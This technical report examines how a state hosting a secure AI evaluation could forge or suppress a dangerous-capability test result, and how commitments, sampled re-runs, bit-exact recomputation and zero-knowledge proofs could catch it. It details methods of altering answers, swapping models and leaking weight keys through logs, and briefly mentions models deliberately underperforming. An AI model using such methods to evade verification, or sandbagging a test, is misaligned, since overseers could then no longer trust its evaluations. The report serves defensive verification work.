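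A host with physical access could also attack the main processor's memory. Encryption is meant to stop the host from reading that memory, but it doesn't necessarily stop the host from damaging it. In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could corrupt the encrypted memory of another virtual machine, and the altered data decrypted to noise. This would not help a host steal the weights, but it could ruin them on their way to the GPU. Checking the model's hash when it loads would not reveal damage that happened afterwards.

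### Changing 31 answers in 1,000

A ruined model may score close to zero, which would look odd if its predecessor had done much better. A host that wants a believable result needs a smaller change.

Suppose a test for dangerous capability has 1,000 questions with written answers, so guessing earns almost nothing. A model passes if it gets under 20 percent right, which makes 199 the highest passing score. The model's true score is 230, so it should fail. The host changes 31 correct answers to wrong ones:

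230 − 31 = 199

The model now passes with 19.9 percent. The host has altered 31 of the 1,000 answers, or 3.1 percent, and left the other 969 unchanged.

The host could instead send some of the questions to a weaker model. If the weaker model would get 100 of the 1,000 right and the host sends it a random fraction q of the questions, the expected score is:

S = 230 × (1 − q) + 100 × q

Setting S to 199 gives q = 31/130, or about 24 percent. The host would have to replace about 240 answers to get the same effect as changing 31 chosen ones, because the original model would have gotten most of the diverted questions wrong anyway.

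| What the host does | Answers that are no longer the model's own | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 31 correct answers | 31 | 199 |
| Sends 24 percent of questions to a weaker model | About 240 | About 199 |
| Replaces the whole model | 1,000 | About 100 |
| Changes only the total | 0 | 199 |

Altering 31 chosen answers is a smaller change than replacing the model, but it requires more control because the host has to know which answers are correct and reach them inside the enclave. The host can replace the model just by getting a different file loaded and accepted, though every answer then comes from the wrong model.

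A replacement model is harder to detect the more closely it resembles the original. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a text classifier could tell different models apart about 98 percent of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80 percent of the time. In the paper's own tests, similar classifiers did no better than guessing when they had to tell a model from a version compressed to eight bits per weight. Such light compression usually has little effect on a model's abilities, so it would help a host only if the true score were very close to the limit.

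An earlier release of the same model may be more useful as a substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested a method for detecting substitution when one answer in ten came from another model. With 200 requests to one provider, the method detected the previous release in only 33 to 69 percent of trials, depending on the prompts. A rival host may not have the previous release of a closed model, but the developer's own state can get it from the company.

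A host that changes only the marks or the total can raise a score as easily as lower it. If the true score were 170, the host could add 30 marks and produce a fail at 200 without writing any good answers. Anyone who later obtained the answers could re-mark them and find the discrepancy, so the host would need to keep the answers secret or falsify them too.

A host may not need to break the enclave if the true score is close to the limit. It could run the test several times and publish only the result it wants. Suppose each answer is an independent draw with a 20.5 percent chance of being right, so the average score is 205. The model would then get 199 or less in about one run in three, and the chance of at least one pass in five runs is:

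1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87 percent

With an average of 230, five runs would give a pass only about 5 percent of the time. A rival host would struggle to do this secretly, because the developer has to release the key to the weights each time the enclave starts. If the host is the developer's own state, the developer could keep releasing the key.

### Keeping the false result believable

After the test, the false score has to agree with repeat tests, the model's public behaviour and the developer's own records.

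A small change is fairly safe from a single repeat test with new questions. If the relying state drew another 1,000 questions from the same large pool, the standard deviation of the model's score would be:

√(1,000 × 0.23 × 0.77) ≈ 13

The gap between two honest runs varies more, with a standard deviation of about 19, so they would differ by 31 or more about one time in ten. A second score of 230 would look suspicious but wouldn't prove the first was false. If the host had replaced the whole model and reported 100, chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Repeating the original questions and comparing individual answers would be a stricter test of either lie.

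A model's public behaviour is more likely to expose a false pass than a false fail, because a model that passes can go on sale, and users, security companies and other governments can then find out what it does. If it readily helps with tasks that it supposedly couldn't do, the relying state will ask why. The host could blame a later update or better prompting, but either explanation would give the relying state a reason to check further.

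If a false fail keeps the model off the market, outsiders never see it. The main evidence against the result is then the developer's own records, which states relying on the evaluation may dismiss as self-serving. But the developer knows what its model can do and has a strong reason to demand a second test. A false pass on the developer's own territory may go unchallenged, because the company and the government both benefit from it.

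Such a pass still works only if everyone who knows the true score stays silent. The company will probably have run similar tests before the official one, so its engineers may have seen results near 230. The government would have to either keep the records of those tests secret or change them and hide the changes.

The Moscow laboratory had this problem. In October 2017, a whistle-blower gave WADA a copy of the laboratory's database, which contained apparent positives that the laboratory had neither reported nor followed up. WADA's experts got access to the official data in January 2019 and copied more than 23 terabytes. They alleged that someone had backdated files, deleted records and removed commands from the logs. A WADA review committee concluded that the alterations had continued while the experts were copying the data.

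RUSADA denied that anyone had manipulated the data. The court found a cover-up but cut the four-year sanction WADA had sought to two years, the Associated Press reported (via CJME). The arbitrators also concluded that the full number of cheats would never be known. The whistle-blower's copy revealed the manipulation, but it could not be used to recover all the missing results.

### Refusal and staged malfunction

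A host that expects an unwelcome result can prevent any result instead of forging one. It can openly refuse to cooperate, preferably with a legal excuse. In November 2017, Russia's sports minister and the president of its Olympic committee told WADA that it couldn't have the Moscow laboratory's stored samples because they were potential evidence in a Russian criminal investigation. WADA did not receive samples until April 2019. A host state could similarly announce that a court or its security service had sealed the evaluation machines.

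The host state could also claim that the equipment had failed. On August 8, 2019, an explosion near the Russian village of Nyonoksa killed seven people and released radioactive particles. Several Russian monitoring stations then stopped sending data to the organisation in Vienna that watches for banned nuclear tests. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reported fears that Russia had shut down the sensors to keep information from foreign observers.

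Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, describes a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress. He calculated that five of Russia's seven stations of this type were extraordinarily unlikely to go quiet independently within days of each other, and even less likely to do so just after a nearby radiological accident. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation. But the calculation assumes independent failures, so it doesn't rule out a shared network fault, and Russian officials had vaguely mentioned network problems.

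The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that the Zalesovo and Bilibino stations stopped transmitting on August 13, the day a simulated plume of particles reached Zalesovo. Bilibino is in the far east of Siberia, outside the area the simulation showed.

Russia's change of explanation is harder to reconcile with an accident. According to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019), officials first said the stations had suffered a signal failure. The foreign ministry then argued that Russia had no obligation to share the data. Russia would have had little need for the second argument if the equipment had failed by accident.

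AI hardware also breaks down, so a host can make the same claim about an evaluation. Some failures leave evidence. Lin and colleagues explain that when an NVIDIA GPU of the A6000's generation detects a memory error it can't correct, it stops working until someone resets it. It then permanently replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare. If the host blamed a memory error, an inspector could ask for the record of that replacement. Proving that a power cut was deliberate would be much harder.

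A host that stops the test early has to guess what the result would have been. The developer's own state can make a good guess from the company's internal tests. A rival host may have to wait for the signed report, which leaves the enclave through the host's network. If the host can read the report, it can deliver only the results it likes. The enclave can make this harder by encrypting the report so that only the other states can open it.

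The agreement's default rule determines whether a missing result helps the host. If a model needs a pass before it can be deployed, a rival host can delay deployment by causing repeated breakdowns. If the developer may deploy the model unless it fails, a breakdown has the same effect as a false pass, which helps a host that is also the developer's own state. The agreement could remove much of this advantage by requiring the test to move to another site if the host misses a deadline.

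## Checking a result without trusting the host

A signed report is only as trustworthy as the enclave that signed it, so a relying state needs checks that still work when the host has broken the enclave. Some checks need almost no resources, while others need the weights or a great deal of computing power. A designer would therefore add the least demanding ones first.

### Commitments before scoring

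A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The party that holds the data x joins it to a random string r and publishes their hash:

c = H(r, x)

Once r and x are revealed, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the data hasn't changed. Without the random string, an outsider could guess the result early by hashing the words "pass" and "fail" and seeing which one matched.

Before the test, the developer would commit to the weights, and the state that wrote the questions would commit to the questions, the correct answers and the marking rules. After the run but before the marking, the host would commit to all the model's outputs. It could do this with a Merkle tree, which hashes each output, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash is left. The host would publish that last hash. It could later reveal one output out of 1,000, along with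 ten other hashes that show the output belongs to the tree.

Once these commitments exist, a host can't switch to a more convenient marking rule after seeing the outputs. Re-marking the committed outputs would also expose any change to the marks or the total, and it requires neither the weights nor a GPU. A test for dangerous capability may produce dangerous outputs, so the re-marking would have to happen somewhere secure.

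The two sides should also fix the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices while it writes. A second run then gives nearly the same answers as the first, so a host whose model averages 205 could no longer run the test five times and publish a lucky pass. Each side commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them with ⊕ to get the seed. Neither side can steer the result if the other's number is random. The agreement should treat a refusal to reveal as a breach, because the side that reveals second can work out the seed before revealing its own number.

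None of this shows that the outputs came from the model, because the host could have altered 31 answers before it committed to the outputs.

### Secret known-answer questions

The checker can also hide questions in the test for which it already knows the model's answers. For example, the developer can run its model on 20 questions at home and commit to the answers. If the host's machine gives clearly different answers under the same settings and seed, something has gone wrong.

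Suppose again that the model gets 230 of 1,000 questions right, and that these 230 include the 20 known-answer questions. The host changes 31 correct answers to wrong ones, choosing them at random. The chance that it misses all 20 is:

C(210, 31) ÷ C(230, 31) ≈ 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The 20 questions would expose the host about 95 percent of the time.

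A rival host can turn a true score of 170 into a false fail by changing any 30 of the 830 wrong answers to correct ones. For the same chance of catching the host, the developer would need nearly 80 known-answer questions that its model gets wrong.

If the reported answers don't match the ones the developer committed to in advance, either the host or the developer could be lying. A developer that expected to fail could commit to false answers so that it could dispute the result later. Known-answer questions are therefore better for triggering a re-run than for proving an accusation.

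These checks also work less well against a false pass. The relying state doesn't have the weights, so it can't run the model at home to see what it would answer. It could plant questions that every recent strong model gets right, or have a public model take the same test in the same enclave and reproduce its answers. But a careful host would not tamper with the easy questions or the public model's run.

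Planting questions with known answers works only if the host can't recognise them. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest online service could defeat such an audit by comparing each incoming question with known test questions, sending likely matches to the genuine model and answering everything else with a cheaper one. The planted questions therefore have to be new, and as varied and difficult as the rest of the test. The checker can't use them again after revealing them to make an accusation.

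### Re-running a random sample

In a re-run check, the host first commits to the outputs. The checker then picks some questions at random, runs the committed model on them using other hardware and compares the answers. This check doesn't need answers prepared in advance.

If the host altered 31 of 1,000 answers, the chance that a random sample of n answers contains none of them is:

P(miss) = C(969, n) ÷ C(1000, n)

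For n = 100 this is about 0.036, so the sample has about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one altered answer. For n = 150 the chance is over 99 percent. The table also covers two other cases. If the true score were 205, the host would need to alter only six answers to reach 199. If the host sent a quarter of the questions to a weaker model, about 240 answers would not come from the model being tested.

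| Answers re-run | 6 altered | 31 altered | 240 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 47% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 27% | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 47% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 150 | 62% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

Small changes near the limit are the hardest to catch. If the host changed six answers, the checker would have to re-run about 390 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. An agreement could avoid this problem by requiring a full re-run whenever the reported score is close to the limit.

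The checker can also improve its odds by sampling only from the group that would contain any altered answers. A host that wants a false pass turns right answers into wrong ones, so all 31 altered answers are among the 801 it reported as wrong. Drawing the 100 from that group raises the chance of detection to between 98 and 99 percent. The gain is much larger for a false fail. If the host replaced 30 wrong answers with right ones to reach 200 right answers, re-running just 20 of those 200 would catch it about 97 percent of the time.

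These figures hold only under certain conditions:

- The host must fix the outputs before it learns which ones the checker will re-run. Otherwise it can alter only answers outside the sample.
- Neither side may predict or steer the choice. The two states can draw the sample with a joint random number, as they did for the seed.
- The host must not control the machines that do the re-run.
- The comparison has to recognise an altered answer. If it did so only 80 percent of the time, re-running 100 answers would catch the host about 93 percent of the time.

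False alarms are a bigger problem than missed alterations. If the comparison wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest answers, a check of 100 answers from an honest host would flag at least one 63 percent of the time. The agreement has to specify how large a mismatch counts and what happens when one is found. The obvious response is to re-run all 1,000 questions, which would also give the true score.

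The two states could re-run the whole test if they had enough computing time. Re-running only a sample takes less computing time and also keeps more of a secret test hidden, because whoever does the re-run has to see the questions. For example, re-running 100 questions from a 1,000-question test reveals a tenth of them.

A 96 percent chance of detection may deter a covert adversary, a party that cheats only when it expects not to be caught. Suppose the host gains G from an undetected lie and loses L if the checker finds it. The host benefits on average from lying only if 0.04 × G is more than 0.96 × L, which means G must be more than 24 times L. No detection rate will deter a state that expects no real penalty.

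### Who can re-run the test

If a rival host falsely reports that a model failed, the developer can rerun the whole test at home if it gets the questions and the seed. It still has to convince other states of the result.

One way to check a result without trusting the host is refereed delegation, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) adapts to AI models. When two servers claim different outputs for the same computation, a referee asks both for their results at the halfway point. If those agree, the dispute is in the second half, and if not, it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until a single step is left, then checks that step itself. A computation with a billion steps takes about 30 rounds.

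In a treaty dispute, the host would run one server and the developer the other. The referee would need only the weights used in the disputed step. The method works if at least one of the two parties is honest, which is a reasonable assumption when they are rivals.

A false pass usually suits both the developer and the host, so neither is likely to expose it. A state that relies on the result but doesn't have the weights can't expose it alone. It needs either a proof it can check without the weights or someone else to re-run the test at a second site, which gives thieves another place to attack. If the weights are public, as with DeepSeek's models, any state with enough hardware can re-run the test.

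### Why honest runs differ

Two honest runs of the same model can give different answers. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the machine processes together. Rounding depends on that order, so two runs of the same prompt can produce slightly different sums. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks. The runs then continue from different text, and their answers diverge.

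Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the highest-scoring token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment by the same lab in which 1,000 identical runs of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced 80 distinct outputs. Changing the hardware adds more variation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong et al., 2026) notes that the same model, prompt and software give different outputs on different GPUs.

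A checker that simply compared texts would therefore accuse honest hosts. A dishonest host could also blame rounding for answers it had altered.

### Comparing answers with a tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues deal with the variation by measuring how far each token is from what a trusted copy of the model would have chosen. A language model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

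zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The seed determines the noise, so a checker with the same seed gets the same noise. It feeds the host's finished answer through the trusted copy and works out, at each position, which token the copy would have picked given the host's text so far. An early difference therefore doesn't make everything after it look wrong. If the copy would have picked token a and the host reported token b, the checker records the gap:

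δ = z_a − z_b

The gap is zero when the host's token matches the checker's, small when the model scored the two almost equally, and large when the model would not have chosen the host's token. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range from honest runs. Checking a finished answer this way is often three to five times faster than generating one.

In the team's tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text, the method distinguished the original almost perfectly from a copy compressed to four bits per weight. Re-running a handful of answers would therefore expose a host that had loaded such a copy.

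Smaller changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different hardware. For one Qwen model, normal differences between A100 and H200 GPUs partly hid a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The change was much easier to detect when both sides used H200s. An agreement should therefore specify the same type of GPU for the test and the re-run.

The tolerance also gives a dishonest host some room to cheat. When two tokens are nearly tied, the host can pick the one it prefers and blame rounding. In a multiple-choice test, the whole answer may be one letter, so a near-tie between two letters would let the host change a mark. To change 31 marks this way, it would need 31 questions on which the model had a right and a wrong answer nearly tied. Longer written answers leave less room to cheat, because the host would have to keep the rest of the text consistent with the model's own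 choices.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed records of the model's internal values instead of its tokens. This version needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit copy. But it would not detect an answer that the host wrote itself, because the host could feed that answer through the genuine model and record internal values that match.

### Recomputing every bit

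Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, removes the tolerance. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers covert adversaries and agreements between rival nations, and argues that the variation between runs is mostly not random. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs were the same. Two cards of the same type in different data centres also matched.

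The one exception was some software for models compressed to integers. This software adds partial results in whatever order they finish, so its outputs are unpredictable. Switching to another routine for the same model solved the problem.

The host would therefore have to record its hardware and software once, and one extra number, the batch size, for each step. With this record, a re-run can be checked for an exact match, and the host can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding. A mismatch could also show that the host ran the test on a different kind of machine from the one it declared.

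The checker doesn't need the same GPUs as the host. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips, including the A100 and H100, and predicts their results bit for bit. Most of Cankaya's checks covered separate parts of Qwen3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, but one covered a complete pass through all 36 layers. GLM-5.1 is about 186 times as large, so for a leading model it would probably be more practical to re-run the test on the same type of GPU and use the program only for disputes.

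This method suits an evaluation better than a commercial service, because a company's batch size changes with the number of customers, while the two states can write a fixed one into the agreed program. They could also use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites a speed loss of about 20 percent for one version of such software, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own. Exact matching would also help a referee, who might otherwise trace a dispute to a harmless rounding difference.

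### Tests that use only the text

A relying state that has neither the weights nor a second site might still compare the reported outputs with text from the model's public service. Cai and colleagues tested several statistical methods of this kind for customers who suspect a service has swapped the model, and found ways to defeat each one.

Asking the model to identify itself was the least reliable method. Models gave their family name and developer, but they answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5 percent of the time. Hidden instructions to claim another identity usually worked.

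A more sophisticated test compares two collections of outputs to check whether the same model could have produced both. Cai and colleagues used 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. For the smaller models, the test detected a switch to an eight-bit copy less than 20 percent of the time, even when the service used the copy for every answer. It worked better on larger models, but a service could weaken it by mixing substitute answers with genuine ones.

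A host that altered 31 answers would leave 97 percent of them genuine, so a test of this kind would almost certainly miss the change. These methods are useful mainly for detecting the crudest deception, in which the host substitutes a completely different model.

Some services publish token scores alongside the text, and these scores allow stronger tests. An agreement could require the enclave to record them, but the checker would still need genuine scores for comparison, and those come from someone who has the weights.

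### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly. It reveals nothing else about the computation. The developer commits to the weights, and whoever runs the model then produces a proof that those weights give a particular answer to a particular question. The checker needs the commitment, the question, the answer and the proof, but not the weights.

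South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed using zero-knowledge proofs for evaluations and combined proofs of a model's outputs on a set of questions into a certificate of its score. The time needed to generate the proofs was the obstacle for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

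The developer can make the proofs on its own machines, which solves both problems with re-runs. A developer that suffers a false fail can show other states how its model really answers without giving them the weights. A relying state that suspects a false pass can demand proofs from the developer and check them on its own computers. The developer has to see the questions to make the proofs, so the relying state would have to retire those questions afterwards.

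#### FlashProve

Anthropic and researchers from several universities and companies released FlashProve in November 2026. They tested it on a version of Llama 4 with about 400 billion parameters, of which the model uses about 17 billion for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference like FlashProve's could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

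Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. At these rates, proofs for 1,000 requests of that length would take about 2.6 hours on one H100, and checking them would take almost five hours on the same 24 threads.

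This speed depends on proving many requests together. For a single request, *Maverick* (2026) reports 58.8 seconds to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times the time ordinary software needs to process the prompt. Proving every reply would be impractical for a company with millions of customers, but two governments could easily do it for 1,000 questions.

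According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a FlashProve proof by default checks one token, the model's top choice after the text so far. This suits a multiple-choice test in which the model answers immediately with a letter. For longer replies, an optional mode checks every token but accepts some that were not the model's top choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, so the test would have to run at temperature zero.

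The check also accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. A host that wanted a false pass could therefore cut off each of the 31 correct answers before the part that answers the question. The agreement could prevent this by also requiring proof that the model itself ended the reply at that point.

The team proved FlashProve's mathematical guarantees in the proof-checking language Lean, which gives them strong support. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so a state would have to compare them itself before relying on the system.

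#### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve proves the results of an integer-only version of the model, because proofs need exact arithmetic. According to Solberg, this version's top choice differs from the ordinary 16-bit model's at 7 to 9 percent of positions. Song's FlashProve-Next, also from November 2026, instead checks the ordinary model as it runs, allowing for rounding at each step. It keeps the weights secret and saves work by checking a random sample of the computation.

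The sampling works much like a re-run check, but inside a single reply. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, the chance that k random checks find some of it is:

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

At the default settings, Song guarantees detection only when at least half of the computational work is skipped or done incorrectly, or when at least half of the tokens break the agreed rule for choosing them. A host could skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering both limits to 10 percent requires 2,073 checks instead of 315, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

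Song chose the defaults to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, which affects most of the computation. A host state that wants a false score can instead run the whole model properly and then change the final verdict in a 500-token answer from right to wrong. That alters perhaps one token in 500, far below even the 10 percent limit, and Song says FlashProve-Next doesn't promise to catch small changes to the output. The proof would fail if the host replaced the entire answer.

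FlashProve-Next is also at an earlier stage than FlashProve. In one of Song's tests, a proof for a model with 600 million parameters took about 450 seconds on a GPU.

#### Sable

Solberg's Sable, another system from November 2026, would catch the altered verdict because changing one token of the reply makes its proof fail. The proof covers every token, the point where the reply ends and any random choices, which come from an agreed seed.

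On one workstation GPU, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 32-billion-parameter model's computation of 4,096 tokens. Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Proving one 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proofs for 1,000 answers of that length would cost $64. The proofs are large, at 106 to 477 mebibytes each, but one processor core can check one in under a minute.

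Sable doesn't hide the weights. Each proof reveals some information about the computation, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Twenty evaluations of 1,000 questions each would reach that number. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public and plans to add zero-knowledge layers.

Like FlashProve, Sable proves an integer version of the model, which is slightly less accurate than the original. Its top choice matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions in one test. On two standard benchmarks, Solberg's integer versions of the Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. On a 1,000-question test, that is a difference of up to 17 answers, more than half of the 31 in the example. The agreement would have to set its limit for the integer version, or the conversion could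 determine whether a model passed.

| | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| What it checks by default | One token after the text so far | A random sample of the computation and tokens | Every token of the reply |
| Catches one altered word in a long answer | Only if that token is the one it checks | Not reliably | Yes |
| Version of the model | Integer | Ordinary | Integer |

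Testing a closed model on long written answers requires both secrecy and an exact check of every token. None of the three systems offers both yet. For now, FlashProve is the best choice for a closed model if the states can design the test around short answers.

#### Cheaper proofs

Some methods need less computation because they guarantee less. In Anchuri and colleagues' main protocol, the server commits to all the model's internal values, and the checker then follows a random path from the answer back to the question, checking one value in each layer. The server prepares the evidence in milliseconds instead of minutes. However, the protocol reveals some of the model's internal values, and its main guarantee covers only the use of a substantially different model. It would be useful as a quick first check on a public model, but it would not protect against 31 altered answers.

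*Maverick* requires no extra work from the server. For the 400-gigabyte Llama 4 model, the checker keeps 3.3 gigabytes of data that lets it verify the server's calculations as they arrive. More than half of this data is the model's embedding table, which is part of the weights, so a developer that wanted to keep its weights completely secret would have to refuse this method.

### What no check covers

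Even a perfect proof shows only that the committed model gave these answers to these questions. Like an enclave, it can't make up for a poor test, for training on stolen questions or for a model that deliberately underperforms. Song similarly points out that a proof can't rule out a model cutting its own reasoning short, because the computation is still correct.

The committed model also has to be the one the developer later deploys. Proofs can help if the developer keeps issuing them for the deployed model, since the relying state can check each one against the commitment from the test. The developer could still deploy a second model, without proofs, for undisclosed customers.

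Tests that let the model use tools leave another gap. In a test of cyberattack skill, the model sends commands to a simulated network and uses the replies to choose its next step. A host that controls the network could make every attack fail, which would lower the model's score even though the model computed each step correctly. Song's proofs don't cover whether replies from outside tools are true. The two states would have to commit to the simulated network as well as the questions, and re-run it along with the model.

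## Where protecting the weights and protecting the result conflict

Many of the defences described so far help against both threats. A list of approved machines, for example, makes it harder to steal the weights or sign a false score. But for some design choices, the option that best protects the weights gives the relying state less reason to believe the result.

| Design choice | Best for the weights | Best for the result |
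|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | One | Several |
| Detail of the logs | A one-word verdict | Full answers and token scores |
| Response to an alarm | Erase everything | Preserve everything |
| Who builds the equipment | The developer state | The relying state |
| Who inspects it last | The developer state | The relying state |

### The number of sites

An agreement could require the same test to be run at several sites and a result to be accepted only if every site reports it. An attacker would then have to compromise every site to get a false result accepted, but still only one to steal the weights, because each site has to decrypt them to run the model.

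Suppose an attacker has a probability p of breaking each site, independently of the others. With n sites:

P(theft) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

P(false result) = pⁿ

The table uses p = 0.1 as an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes that a broken site both leaks the weights and reports whatever result the attacker wants.

| Sites | Weights leak from at least one | All sites agree on a false result | Sites disagree |
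|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.001 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.0001 | 0.34 |

A second site nearly doubles the risk of theft and cuts the risk of a false result to a tenth. It also leaves an 18 percent chance that the sites disagree, which may be enough for a host that only wants to delay a model. With three sites, the agreement could accept the majority's result, so that one broken site couldn't block the test. The risk of a false result would then be 2.8 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if all three sites had to agree.

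Whether to add a site depends on how the loss from a false result, F, compares with the loss from a theft, T. A second site adds 0.09 × T to the expected loss and removes 0.09 × F, so it is worth adding only if F is greater than T. A third site adds 0.081 × T and removes only 0.009 × F, so F would have to be more than nine times T. These figures leave out the losses from disagreements and the cost of running the extra sites.

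This problem also arises in services that run on several servers to survive an attack on some of them. Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003), in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, point out that adding servers, or making them more different from each other, makes the service harder to bring down but also makes it more likely that at least one server has an exploitable bug. Compromising one server is enough to expose the data.

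The proposed solution is a "privacy firewall", a set of machines between the servers and the outside world that discards any reply the majority of servers did not give. A hacked server can still read the data but can't send it out in a false reply. With the firewall, the prototype was 16 percent slower than an earlier replicated system on a file-storage benchmark. The firewall is designed for attackers who exploit software bugs remotely, and it would not stop a host state that opened the server and read its memory.

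### Why the sites would not fail independently

The 0.01 and 0.001 in the table depend on the sites being independent, which is hard to achieve with AI hardware. Trask and colleagues note that the lowest layers of an enclave, the processor's microcode and security firmware, are closed-source and identical for every user. They count the uniformity as an advantage, because an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim. But a flaw in those layers is present at every site that uses the same hardware. A state that attacks both sites can also develop its method once, in its own laboratory, and use it at both.

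Using different products at each site helps less than one might expect. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested separately written versions of the same program. Each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to prevent such shared failures. Using Intel processors at one site and AMD processors at the other is a larger difference, but both encrypt memory deterministically, and DDRop affects both.

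Suppose half of each site's 10 percent risk comes from a flaw that breaks every site at once, and the other half is independent.

| Sites | Theft, all risk independent | Theft, half shared | False result, all risk independent | False result, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The risk of a false result now stays at 5 percent or more, however many sites the agreement adds. A third site would be worth adding only if a false result were 18 times as bad as a theft. The condition for adding a second site doesn't change, because the shared flaw reduces that site's benefit and harm by the same amount.

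Choosing the right hosts can help more than choosing the right chips. If one site is in the rival state and the other is in the developer's own state, the second site adds little risk of theft, and the two hosts normally want opposite false results. If both report the same score, a lie is unlikely unless they are trading favours. If they report different scores, they need a way to settle the dispute, such as the step-by-step referee described earlier. The relying state would also have to retire any test questions that the developer's state had seen.

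### The detail of the logs

A relying state can check more if the enclave reports more. It can't re-mark the answers if it receives only a verdict, and it needs the original answers, the seed and sometimes the token scores to check the result by re-running the evaluation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes security hardware for AI chips that would guarantee to each side that the other learns only the final result of the evaluation.

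Detailed logs put the weights at risk partly because a thief can hide stolen data in them. The table shows how much data each kind of log could carry for a test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, using a model with a 128,000-token vocabulary.

| What the enclave releases | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| A score out of 1,000 | About 10 bits |
| The text of the answers | About 1 megabyte |
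| A two-byte score for every possible token at every position | 128 gigabytes |

A one-megabyte log is far too small to hold a terabyte of weights, but it could hold the 256-bit key to the weights file more than 30,000 times. A score out of 1,000 is too small to hold the key.

A host that has broken the enclave on its own machine can read the key from memory and doesn't need the log. The size of the log matters when guards or a sealed enclosure keep the thief away from the memory. It also matters when the test runs in the developer's country and the rival has supplied part of the hardware or software.

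One compromise is to record everything but release only hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses this approach for whole data centres. The data centre's owner keeps the traffic and gives the other side hashes of it. If a dispute arises, the owner must produce the data that matches a given hash, and a protected facility examines it without showing it to the other side.

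Hashes can also hide a key, since a common hash is 256 bits long and looks random, like an AES-256 key. The design therefore splits the optical fibre that carries the hashes, so that the owner receives a copy of every bit and can recompute each hash. In an evaluation, the developer could do this check before the hashes are released. It could then stop a stolen key from getting out, but it could also hold back a log that showed its model failing, so the agreement would have to treat a missing log as a failed test.

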